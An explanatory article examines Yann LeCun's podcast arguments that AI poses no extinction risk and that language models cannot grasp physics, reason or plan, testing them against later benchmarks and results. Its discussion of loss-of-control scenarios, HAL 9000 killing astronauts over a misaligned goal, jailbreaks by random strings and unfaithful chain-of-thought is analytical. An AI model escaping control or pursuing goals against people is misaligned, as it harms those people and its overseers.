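# Yann LeCun's podcast arguments against AI existential risk, and how far they spoke for Meta

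## Who was Yann LeCun at Meta, and what did he say on podcasts about AI risk?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern artificial intelligence (AI). He spent twelve years at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, the last seven as its chief AI scientist. He became one of the most prominent researchers to argue in public that AI does not threaten humanity with extinction. He made much of that case in interviews of about an hour or more, on Lex Fridman's podcast and other programmes. Until the end of 2025 he was a senior figure at one of the world's largest AI developers, so a listener could easily take his opinions for the company's.

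### Career

LeCun's scientific reputation rests on his work on the convolutional neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by changing the strengths of the connections, called weights. A convolutional network searches every part of an image for the same small patterns, such as edges, so it needs far fewer weights than a network that treats each part separately. The Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM (2019), credits LeCun with being the first to train such a network on images of handwritten digits, in the late 1980s. At Bell Labs, he and his colleagues used the idea to build systems that read checks.

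Early in his career, LeCun met Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two men he would later argue with. He did postdoctoral work under Hinton in Toronto. During that time he gave a talk in Montreal, where Bengio, then a master's student, impressed him with his questions, and LeCun later hired him at Bell Labs, according to Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019). All three kept working on neural networks around 2000, when most of their field doubted that the approach would achieve much. In March 2019 the ACM jointly awarded them the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing.

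LeCun had been a professor at New York University for ten years when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, asked him to set up an AI laboratory. LeCun told the journalist Kara Swisher in On With Kara Swisher's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source* (2024) that he set three conditions: he would not move from New York, he would keep his university post, and the laboratory would publish all its research and release its code. Zuckerberg accepted. Fortune (2025) dates LeCun's arrival to December 2013. The laboratory was first called Facebook AI Research, or FAIR, and is now called Fundamental AI Research.

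According to Reuters, LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, five as FAIR's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist. Associated Press (2025) reported that he stepped down as director in 2018 but kept the title of chief AI scientist. Interviewers tended to blur the two roles. In 2024, six years after he had stopped directing the laboratory, Swisher introduced him as the man who oversaw it. How much say he had in the company's decisions needs separate evidence. He left Meta at the end of 2025. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists his current posts as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which he founded on leaving Meta, and professor at New York University.

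### The terms of the argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. People who see such a risk in AI mostly worry about machines that surpass human abilities and escape human control, though some worry as much about people who might use AI to make a biological weapon. LeCun uses the word "doomers" for those who think AI may well escape control and kill everyone.

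Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. LeCun dislikes the term because he thinks human intelligence is itself "very specialized", as he told Swisher. He prefers human-level AI or advanced machine intelligence, a phrase he later used to name his company.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Developers feed the network a huge amount of writing, which LeCun estimated in 2024 at roughly 20 trillion words, and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. Companies then train the model further, with people judging or correcting its output, so that it carries out particular tasks and produces less nonsense. To write an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary,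 picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. Engineers call this method autoregressive.

Meta began releasing its Llama language models as open-weight models in 2023, which means anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights. LeCun and the company usually call Llama "open source", although he acknowledged to Swisher that Meta does not release the training data or most of the training code. Once people have downloaded Llama, Meta cannot withdraw their copies, as it could withdraw access to a model it sold only through its own servers.

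### How the three laureates divided

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had disagreed before, mostly in private and over technical matters. In 2023 they disagreed over the risk of human extinction from AI. According to jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of advanced AI, and said it was not clear to him that "we can solve this problem". Later that month Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay about autonomous systems that could catastrophically harm a large part of humanity.

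On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the statement read: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported that LeCun had not signed by that day. The Decoder noted that Meta was also missing, while executives from Microsoft and Google had signed.

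LeCun made clear why he had not signed. In June 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he had called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". TIME's profile *Yann LeCun* reports that he compared such fears to an "apocalyptic cult".

Eighteen months later, LeCun told Swisher how he, Hinton and Bengio differ. He said Hinton believes that current language models have subjective experience, and that he thinks Hinton is completely wrong. This disagreement seems to have little bearing on extinction, since a machine could do great damage without feeling anything. Bengio, he said, worries a little about machines taking over but more about bad people using AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. LeCun considers these dangers wildly inflated. His summary doesn't fit well with Bengio's essay of May 2023, which was about the danger from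 autonomous AI. LeCun still called both men good friends, and he used the word "delusional" only for more extreme campaigners for regulation.

### The interviews from 2019 to 2026

In August 2019, five months after the announcement of his Turing Award, LeCun appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, then called the Artificial Intelligence Podcast. Fridman introduced him as a vice president and chief AI scientist at Facebook. The episode, *Yann LeCun*, opens with a discussion of HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts because it expects them to interfere with its mission. Fridman asked whether HAL was flawed or evil. LeCun said it was neither and called it an example of value misalignment, in which someone gives a machine an objective without constraints such as not killing people, and the machine does damage in pursuing it.

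LeCun did not find the problem very new. He said societies have always used laws to restrain people who would otherwise do harm, and he described those laws as objective functions, which are formulas that score outcomes as better or worse. He suggested that designers could hardwire some rules into autonomous machines, much as doctors swear the Hippocratic oath. But he said nobody had autonomous intelligent machines yet, only specialized ones trained to do one thing. He considered the question of how to set an autonomous machine's objective "a little too abstract" until someone had an idea of how to design one.

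So in 2019 LeCun already accepted that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal could do harm, which is the starting point for many people who worry about AI risk. He disagreed with them about the timing and about how hard the problem would be to fix.

He returned to Fridman's programme in January 2022. His next confirmed appearance was on 14 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, when he was the guest on 20VC's *Yann LeCun on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Dominate Humanity* (2023), with the title of vice president and chief AI scientist at Meta. According to the programme's notes, he called the idea that AI is dangerous nonsense, said it was crazy to assume that AI would even want to dominate humans, and thought Elon Musk was wrong to ask for a pause in AI development. This was a firmer position than he had taken in 2019, when he set aside the question of machines'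 objectives as too abstract for the time being.

The fullest version came in March 2024, on his third visit to Fridman, again as Meta's chief AI scientist. A chapter of about a quarter of an hour in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* carries the heading "AI doomers". Fridman asked him to explain their view and say why it was wrong, and LeCun answered that their scenarios rest on assumptions that are "mostly false". He took these one at a time:

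- Superintelligence will not arrive as an event, with someone switching on a machine that then takes over. Researchers will first build systems about as smart as a cat and work upwards, adding guardrails as they go. A guardrail, in his usage, is a term in the system's objective that rules out harmful actions.
- Humanity will not face a single rogue machine. Many groups will be building AI, and the well-behaved systems can act as police against the others.
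- Intelligence does not bring a wish to rule. Baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate because they are social animals, whereas orangutans, which are nearly as clever as people, do not have it, and engineers need not build it in.
- A small mistake in the guardrails would not kill everyone. Engineers would find it and correct it, as they did over decades with the jet engine.

Fridman then asked about an AI so persuasive that a government could use it as a weapon. LeCun said it would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would treat it as spam. He didn't think AI was like nuclear weapons, where it mattered enormously who got there first, because advances in AI spread through the industry within months. He thought the greatest danger was that a few companies with closed systems would come to control everyone's supply of information.

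In the same conversation, he agreed that language models are not controllable. He also conceded that guardrails would be hard to design, that there would be no mathematical proof of safety, and that systems would sometimes do things nobody expected. He was confident in repeated correction and in a kind of AI he called objective-driven, which would choose its actions by searching for those that best meet a set objective within its guardrails.

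LeCun gave two more interviews under the same title at the end of 2024. In Swisher's, which she recorded before an audience in Washington and released on 21 December, he repeated the 2019 argument with a new example. Asked about safety, he imagined someone in the 1920s asking how to make transatlantic jet travel safe, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Until there is a design for human-level AI, he said, the question "makes no sense". A few minutes later he nonetheless described objective-driven AI as a design whose guardrails would guarantee safe behaviour. That guarantee seems premature if it is too soon to ask how such machines can be made safe. Into the Impossible With Brian Keating's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun* (2024) followed eight days later and has a chapter on preventing loss of control over powerful AI.

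Meanwhile, his forecast moved a little. In March 2024 he told Fridman that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". In December he told Swisher that it would take five or six years at the earliest, and that ten or more was still more likely.

In 2025 LeCun's interviews focused less on the doomers and more on the technology. On 19 March, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued on Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025) that making language models larger would never produce human-level AI. In April he appeared, again in that role, on an engineering school's programme about the nature of intelligence (Pappas, 2025, *Innovation & Impact Podcast*). When he appeared on The Information Bottleneck's *Yann LeCun* (2025) on 15 December, he was in his last weeks at Meta and already talking about his new company. He called the industry's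 plan to reach superintelligence by training language models on ever more data and refining them with human help "complete bullshit". If he is right, developing today's language models further will not produce the superintelligence people fear.

The first long interview after his departure that bears directly on risk is Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (15 May 2026), which presents him as Meta's former chief AI scientist. In it he argued that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". He had earlier told Swisher that they were "to some extent" intrinsically unsafe, adding that many people would hate him for saying so. He had not softened his view on extinction. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), published eleven days before the interview, reported that he considered fears of it wrong, and also "extremely destructive"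 because they were making some teenagers depressed. In a public conversation that year at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he acknowledged that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding but repeated, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, that they are not a path to human-level intelligence.

### Three claims

LeCun mainly argues that language models are useful but will not lead to human-level AI, that a better design with explicit objectives and guardrails can be made safe, and that the scenarios in which AI kills everyone depend on false assumptions about how it will arrive and what goals it will have.

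LeCun's claims depend on one another. He grants that language models are hard to control, but this barely weakens his argument as long as they never become powerful enough for it to matter. If they did reach human-level ability, they would be the kind of system he himself calls unsafe, and the merits of a different design would be little help if nobody had used it.

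## Why did he think text cannot teach a machine how the world works?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun argued that language models could not learn to understand the physical world from text, however much of it developers used, because text contains too little information. He considered this understanding one of four abilities essential to intelligence, along with remembering, reasoning and planning. He said language models had none of these, or only very primitive versions.

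### Text and sight in bytes

He compared a language model with a four-year-old child. Developers were then training models on about 10¹³ tokens of text. At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and he estimated that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. The child, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun put the capacity of the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes a second, which gives:

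16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

So the child's eyes have delivered nearly 58 times as many bytes as the model's training text contains. LeCun rounds the child's total down to 10¹⁵ bytes, which makes the ratio fifty. The ratio depends on the estimates used. In December 2024 he gave Swisher a figure of roughly 20 trillion words of text, which implies a ratio of only twenty to thirty, though that is still large. He has kept using the comparison since leaving Meta. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported him making it at a conference in Paris in July 2026.

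He concluded that most human knowledge, and everything that animals learn, comes from observing the world and interacting with it. He thought a simulated world might work, since it too could be much richer than language.

### Moravec's paradox

LeCun also pointed to what machines still could not do. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers do well at some of the tasks people find hardest, such as chess, and badly at things that people and animals do without thinking. LeCun gave Fridman more recent examples. Language models can pass the bar exam, he said, but no machine can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher on the first try, as a 10-year-old can. He ranked language models below cats and dogs, which have no language but can plan complex actions and imagine the results.

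These examples are about how fast a machine learns as well as what it can do, so a self-driving car that needed years of engineering and millions of miles of data would not refute his argument.

But Moravec's paradox is awkward support for LeCun's confidence that AI will not cause human extinction. If skill in one area is a poor guide to skill in another, a machine that cannot fill a dishwasher might still be far better than people at breaking into computers. To conclude that machines with poor physical understanding are safe, LeCun also needs to claim that they could not reason or plan well enough to be dangerous.

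### Why he gave up on predicting pixels

To make use of the richness of sight, LeCun and his colleagues at FAIR tried for about ten years to train networks on video the way developers train language models on text, by having them predict what comes next. He called the result essentially "a complete failure".

He blamed the difference between words and images. A language model can handle uncertainty about the next token because its vocabulary is a finite list, but nobody has such a list of possible video frames. When a camera pans across a room, a network might predict more wall, but it cannot predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details.

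His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works with representations, which are lists of numbers that summarize an input. FAIR's video version, V-JEPA, learns in four steps:

1. The training program hides part of a video clip, usually the same region in every frame.
2. One encoder, a network that turns video into a representation, processes the clip with the gap in it. A second encoder processes the whole clip.
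3. A third network, the predictor, uses the first representation to estimate the second.
4. The program measures the distance between the estimate and the second representation, then adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, the program minimizes ‖P(E(masked clip)) − E′(full clip)‖, where E and E′ are the two encoders and P is the predictor. The formula doesn't compare pixels, so the encoders can leave out whatever nobody could predict. On a windy street, the representation can record that leaves are moving without tracking each leaf. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun compared this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring each molecule's position and speed.

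The method can fail in a way LeCun calls collapse. If both encoders produce the same output for every video, such as a row of zeros, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. Older methods prevented this by also using pairs of unrelated images and pushing their representations apart. V-JEPA instead makes the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first and never trains it directly. If engineers also give the predictor an action, such as a turn of a steering wheel, it becomes a world model that a machine could use for planning.

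### Whether language already contains the physics

Fridman made two objections. He first suggested that people have already compressed their experience into language, so a byte of text may be worth many bytes of video. LeCun agreed that text is compressed but thought this made it worse training material. A network that learns by predicting missing parts of its input needs redundancy, meaning that some parts can be worked out from others, and video has far more redundancy than text.

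Fridman then argued that text contains physical knowledge implicitly. If he knocked over a cup, he said, LeCun would probably make fun of him, and the joke would imply that cups fall and mugs break. He suggested that a trillion such jokes might add up to a working knowledge of gravity. LeCun replied that people do not need to tell each other what everybody knows, and that most of what babies learn about the world is not in text.

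Later research partly supports Fridman. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes language models that learned a lot about the visual world from text alone, enough to help them learn visual tasks from relatively little data. Text therefore seems to contain more information about the physical world than LeCun allowed. But a model that knows what things look like may still be unable to predict how they will move.

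LeCun's reply about redundancy also weakens his own arithmetic. If video is useful because so much of it repeats, then 10¹⁵ bytes greatly overstates how much distinct information a child receives. He also designed JEPA to discard most of the detail in a video, so he can hardly count that detail as knowledge when he compares a child with a chatbot. Sight surely provides some things that text lacks, but we can't measure how much they matter by counting bytes.

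### What multimodal models can do

Multimodal models are language models that also accept images, sound or video. LeCun told Fridman that the early ones were "basically hacks" and did not understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment".

Language models have since become excellent at university physics. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% on mechanics and electromagnetism problems that included diagrams. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked the grading of three leading models' answers on written physics tests. They traced some of the apparent mistakes to faulty questions or grading, and found that the models were close to the maximum score on leading tests.

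The same kind of model does much worse when it has to look at a scene and predict what will happen. In *BilliardPhys-Bench* (2026), two Gemini 3 models scored 54% and 58% on predicting the movement of billiard balls, behind the best GPT models. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), a November test of the physical reasoning a robot would need, the best of six models got about half the answers right. This gap is an example of Moravec's paradox within a single subject. *PhysicsMind* (2026) found a smaller gap on simple mechanics, where OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 70% of questions about balance and levers.

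Extra training improves scores but doesn't necessarily produce general understanding. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steady a tower by sliding its top block sideways, and it earned almost the maximum reward of 20. When the loose block started on the floor beside the tower and had to be slid to the same central position, the model's reward was about zero. Learning by trial and error worked no better than copying correct answers. The model was small and each trial was a single move, so this is a weak test of whether interaction helps, but it does show that a model can score highly on one task and fail a closely related one.

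### What JEPA models can do

Researchers test video models with a method from infant psychology. Babies tend to look longer at events that should be impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. For a video model, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time and call it surprise. They show the model two matching clips, one possible and one impossible, and mark it correct if its error is larger on the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

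LeCun co-wrote the paper that reported the first big success, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025). V-JEPA scored 98% on a test called IntPhys, while a model that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models did little better than chance. V-JEPA scored above chance even when trained on 128 hours of video, which suggests that the number of bytes was not decisive. It did much worse on two other tests, scoring 66% and 62%, and had trouble with collisions and solid objects. The researchers cautioned that their results did not show that language models could never learn intuitive physics.

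Four months later, researchers at FAIR published a harder test with realistic scenes and moving cameras. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, reported the best run for each model:

| Model | What it predicts | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | video tokens | 85.4% | 49.4% |
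| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Humans | – | – | 96.4% |

V-JEPA's advantage nearly disappeared on the new test. The original test also had a flaw. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that the test's makers had created impossible clips by joining two separately rendered videos, and that the faint visual noise changed at the join. A model could detect the join without knowing any physics. On a repaired version, the best models, including V-JEPA 2, scored about 71%. The 98% score is therefore poor evidence that V-JEPA had learned how objects behave.

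Surprise may be the wrong thing to measure. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, tested V-JEPA 2 on a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. Its average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, even when the platform made stopping the only possible outcome. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, found that V-JEPA models sometimes get the right answer because of errors in parts of the picture where nothing impossible has happened. V-JEPA 2 had still learned something, because when Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its representations, the classifier told possible from impossible events 58% of the time, against 49% for a model that predicts pixels.

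V-JEPA 2 also has difficulty with hidden objects. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball and checked whether the predictor's output looked more like a scene with the ball or without it. In their main test, the output looked more like the empty scene within 0.3 seconds. Cosmos, which generates video token by token, did better when the hidden object was stationary, even though it is the kind of generative model LeCun had told people to abandon. Both models failed when a moving container carried the object away. Brief extra training on artificial scenes with containers fixed V-JEPA 2's problem in those scenes, so the fault seems to lie in how FAIR trained it and not in JEPA itself. Some simpler JEPA designs have a more basic fault. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a model whose target is a single frame cannot learn velocity from that target, because a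 still image contains no information about velocity. The paper also proposes a remedy.

The closest thing to a direct test of LeCun's comparison with a child came from New York University, where he is a professor. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. The video covered only about 3% of a four-year-old's waking hours, so the result does not refute him. But V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than a million hours, over sixty times a four-year-old's waking hours, scored just 52% in the same study. Su and colleagues suggest that children may need to connect what they see with their own movements, whereas LeCun had told Fridman that babies learn mostly by observation in their first months.

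Villar-Corrales and colleagues, working at Meta after LeCun had left, compared a JEPA model, LeCun's alternative to language models, with Gemini 4 Argon on problems that require both sight and sound, such as matching the sound of drum strikes to the right video. The JEPA model averaged 65.5% and Gemini 65.3%, while people scored far higher. The JEPA model was much better at judging timing in computer-generated clips, though Gemini was disadvantaged by receiving only a few frames per second. Gemini was better at recognizing materials in real recordings. LeCun was right that language models lack a child's understanding of the physical world, but his alternative lacks it too.

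JEPA has a stronger record in robotics. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers adapted V-JEPA 2 with less than 62 hours of robot video, after which it could plan robot arm movements without training on the specific task. That supports LeCun's idea that a machine can learn a lot by watching and then need little practice. These systems still fail at longer tasks. In simulated houses, a world model that Villar-Corrales and colleagues built on their JEPA reached goals two seconds away in 92% of attempts, but goals in another room, five to ten meters away, in only 1.7%.

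## Why did he think language models cannot reason or plan?

LeCun told Fridman in March 2024 that language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". He partly blamed their poor grasp of the physical world. He also argued that their errors accumulate as an answer gets longer, and that they use the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question.

### Accumulating errors

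LeCun used the first argument to explain hallucinations, the false or nonsensical statements that language models produce so fluently. Each time a model picks a token, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, there is some probability that the token will take the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. Call this probability e. If errors are independent of one another, and no answer ever recovers from one, an answer of n tokens is still right with this probability:

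(1 − e)ⁿ

Even a small e then makes a long answer unlikely to be right. If e = 0.01, meaning one token in a hundred goes wrong, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right. For 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, the chance is about 0.004%.

LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". In real text, the risk of error varies widely between tokens because grammar and context almost fully determine many of them. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens involve a real choice, and each of those has a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer is right 61% of the time.

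He did not mention the other assumption, that an answer never recovers from an error, but it matters more. A model can write down a wrong sum and correct it on the next line. Suppose it corrects 99% of its errors. The effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and a 1,000-token answer comes out right about 90% of the time. Accuracy still declines with length, reaching 37% at 10,000 tokens, but without corrections it would fall that low after 100.

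Fridman suggested that there might be a "gravitational pull" towards the truth, since true statements should be well represented in the training text. LeCun disagreed. He said developers can collect good answers to perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest form a very long tail, and the prompts used in training are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. He thought such a system ends up as "a giant lookup table" and can fail on prompts outside that fraction. For example, a string of random characters can make a model ignore its safety training, and replacing a few words of a question with the same words in another language can turn a good answer into nonsense.

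This is a better argument than the formula, because it allows e to be low for familiar questions and high for strange ones. But it is hard to test. In March 2025 Alex Kantrowitz, the host of Big Technology Podcast, told LeCun that ChatGPT could now say what happens when someone lets go of one side of a sheet of paper, which it had got wrong two years earlier. LeCun replied that OpenAI had quite possibly hired someone who trained it on the answer. That may be true, but he could say the same whenever a model answers a question that somebody has asked before, so a fairer test would use problems that nobody had solved.

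### The same computation for every token

A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers of its network. LeCun gave 36 and 92 as examples. The computation behind an answer is therefore roughly that of one pass multiplied by the number of tokens, though each pass takes a little more as the text grows because the model has more to look back over. LeCun told Fridman that the model would use the same amount of computation for answers of the same length, whether the question was easy, hard or impossible to answer.

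In July 2025, LeCun gave a public interview to Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that a model required to answer yes or no can spend only one token's worth of computation on its decision, whereas people take longer over harder questions.

Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2, and LeCun thought language models had only the first. He told Kantrowitz about a chess grandmaster who played some 50 people at once and beat LeCun in about ten moves. The grandmaster needed only System 1 to beat an opponent that weak. Against another grandmaster, he would have had to imagine moves and their consequences, which LeCun said language models had no way of doing.

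The argument is sound for a model that has to answer immediately. But by LeCun's own account, a model that writes more tokens before it answers does more computation, so the argument may not apply to it.

### What reasoning models changed

Engineers took that way out. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it gives its answer. A common way to train one is as follows:

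1. The model writes many attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks the results, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running a piece of code.
3. The training process adjusts the weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

This weakens both of LeCun's arguments. A model that writes 20,000 tokens before it says yes or no does about 20,000 times as much computation as one that answers immediately, and it can learn to write more when a problem is harder. The training also rewards a model for noticing and fixing its mistakes, so the assumption that an answer never recovers from a mistake no longer holds.

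In March 2025 LeCun told Kantrowitz that having a model write extra tokens works surprisingly well up to a point, but is very limited and is not real reasoning. To him, reasoning means searching through possible solutions for one that passes a test, and he said language models have no mechanism for this. Engineers have to add it from outside, by having the model write a great many answers and using a separate system to pick the best. He compared this to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random and checking which version works. He argued that people search in their heads, using a mental model that has little to do with words.

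He was right that this kind of search can be wasteful, but how wasteful depends on when the system checks its work. For the 1,000-token answer with a 1% error rate per token, a system that checks only complete answers would need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million tokens. If it can check every 100 tokens and rewrite only the faulty stretch, it needs fewer than three attempts per stretch on average and about 2,700 tokens in total. A model that makes errors can therefore complete very long tasks if it has a reliable way to check each step.

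Some critics doubt that the steps a model writes out, however plausible, reflect how it reached its answer. According to Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has argued for years that people make too much of these reasoning traces. A mismatch would be a serious problem for anyone who hoped to supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, but the model's answer could still be correct.

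### Whether he counts them as language models

When Thompson asked whether language models would ever reach human intelligence, LeCun said that something would, but that "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". He similarly told Manyika in 2026 that existing systems that generate many candidates and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs".

The programmer who blogs as antirez accused people who make this kind of distinction of changing their story to look less wrong. He pointed out that DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, is a purely autoregressive model that predicts the next token, the design that critics had called hopeless. R1 writes a single long chain of thought, with no second network choosing among candidates. It is therefore still a language model by LeCun's own definition, and its abilities are evidence against his view.

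His position in March 2024 was easier to test. He told Fridman that many systems would be able to plan their answers over the next few years, but that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, six months later. He was right that the ability was coming, but he was wrong about the design in at least one case, because DeepSeek's R1 is autoregressive.

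### Planning a trip and finishing a task

LeCun's usual example of planning is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The traveller has to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up from a chair, and so on down to individual muscle movements. Nobody could plan the whole trip at the level of muscles, so people plan in layers and fill in the details as they go. LeCun said nobody knew how to train a machine to learn the right layers.

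Fridman asked whether a language model could plan by listing ten steps and then ten smaller steps for each. LeCun conceded that a model could produce such a plan, down to the level that words can describe, if its training had included similar plans. He also admitted that most people learn their high-level plans from others rather than inventing them. So he was really claiming that language models cannot plan in unfamiliar situations or control a body, though a system that works entirely through a computer does not need to control one.

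In March 2025 he told Kantrowitz that everybody was talking about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, but that nobody knew how to build them except by having them repeat plans from their training. That same month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the best agent succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that took skilled people around an hour. The length of task that the best agents could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

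If a task fails as soon as one step goes wrong, LeCun's error formula implies that half of all attempts succeed at a length of about 0.69/e. Each doubling of that length therefore means that e, the rate of uncorrected errors, has halved. In LeCun's formula, e is a fixed property of autoregressive models, but METR's results suggest that it was falling quickly.

After leaving Meta, LeCun still argued that language models cannot plan because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions. He said this to the interviewer Jacob Effron, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*.

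### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the fairer test, because an open problem has no known answer for a model to repeat. LeCun told Kantrowitz in March 2025 that language models were good at retrieving existing solutions but not at finding new solutions to new problems. De Toffoli and Duede list several counterexamples from the following year in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released solutions to hundreds more open questions.

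On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about where the zeta function equals zero, and it has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Few people expected the proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him at dinner the night before whether AI would need several more years to do it. His title mocks an old description of language models as machines that merely parrot their training text.

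The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that a group of independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

By LeCun's formula, even if each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right would be about 0.000004%. No language model is nearly reliable enough to write such a proof without correction. But the formula applies only when nobody, including the model, checks the work. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a mistake creates some extra work but need not spoil everything after it.

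This division of labour fits LeCun's view of intelligence, since he told Manyika that solving a problem takes one component to search for solutions and another to test them. Here a language model could do much of the searching, and an ordinary program did the testing. He could fairly say that the combination is more than a pure language model. But the part that came up with new mathematics was a language model, and it did not need the new kind of architecture he had told Kantrowitz was necessary.

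Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized language models, gives the human more of the credit. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the work extensively over months, and concludes that it does not mean AGI has arrived. Marcus has a good case that the proof does not show a machine choosing and pursuing a research project alone, but it does show a language model doing far more than retrieving what people already knew, since nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis.

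De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, which a proof nobody can follow doesn't do. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on whether a language model can carry out a long chain of correct reasoning, or on how much damage such a system could do.

### What he conceded in Seoul

LeCun had already hinted at an exception for mathematics in July 2025. He told Thompson that people do most of their thinking in their heads and do not need to write it down, "unless you do mathematics, which is a special case, or perhaps coding".

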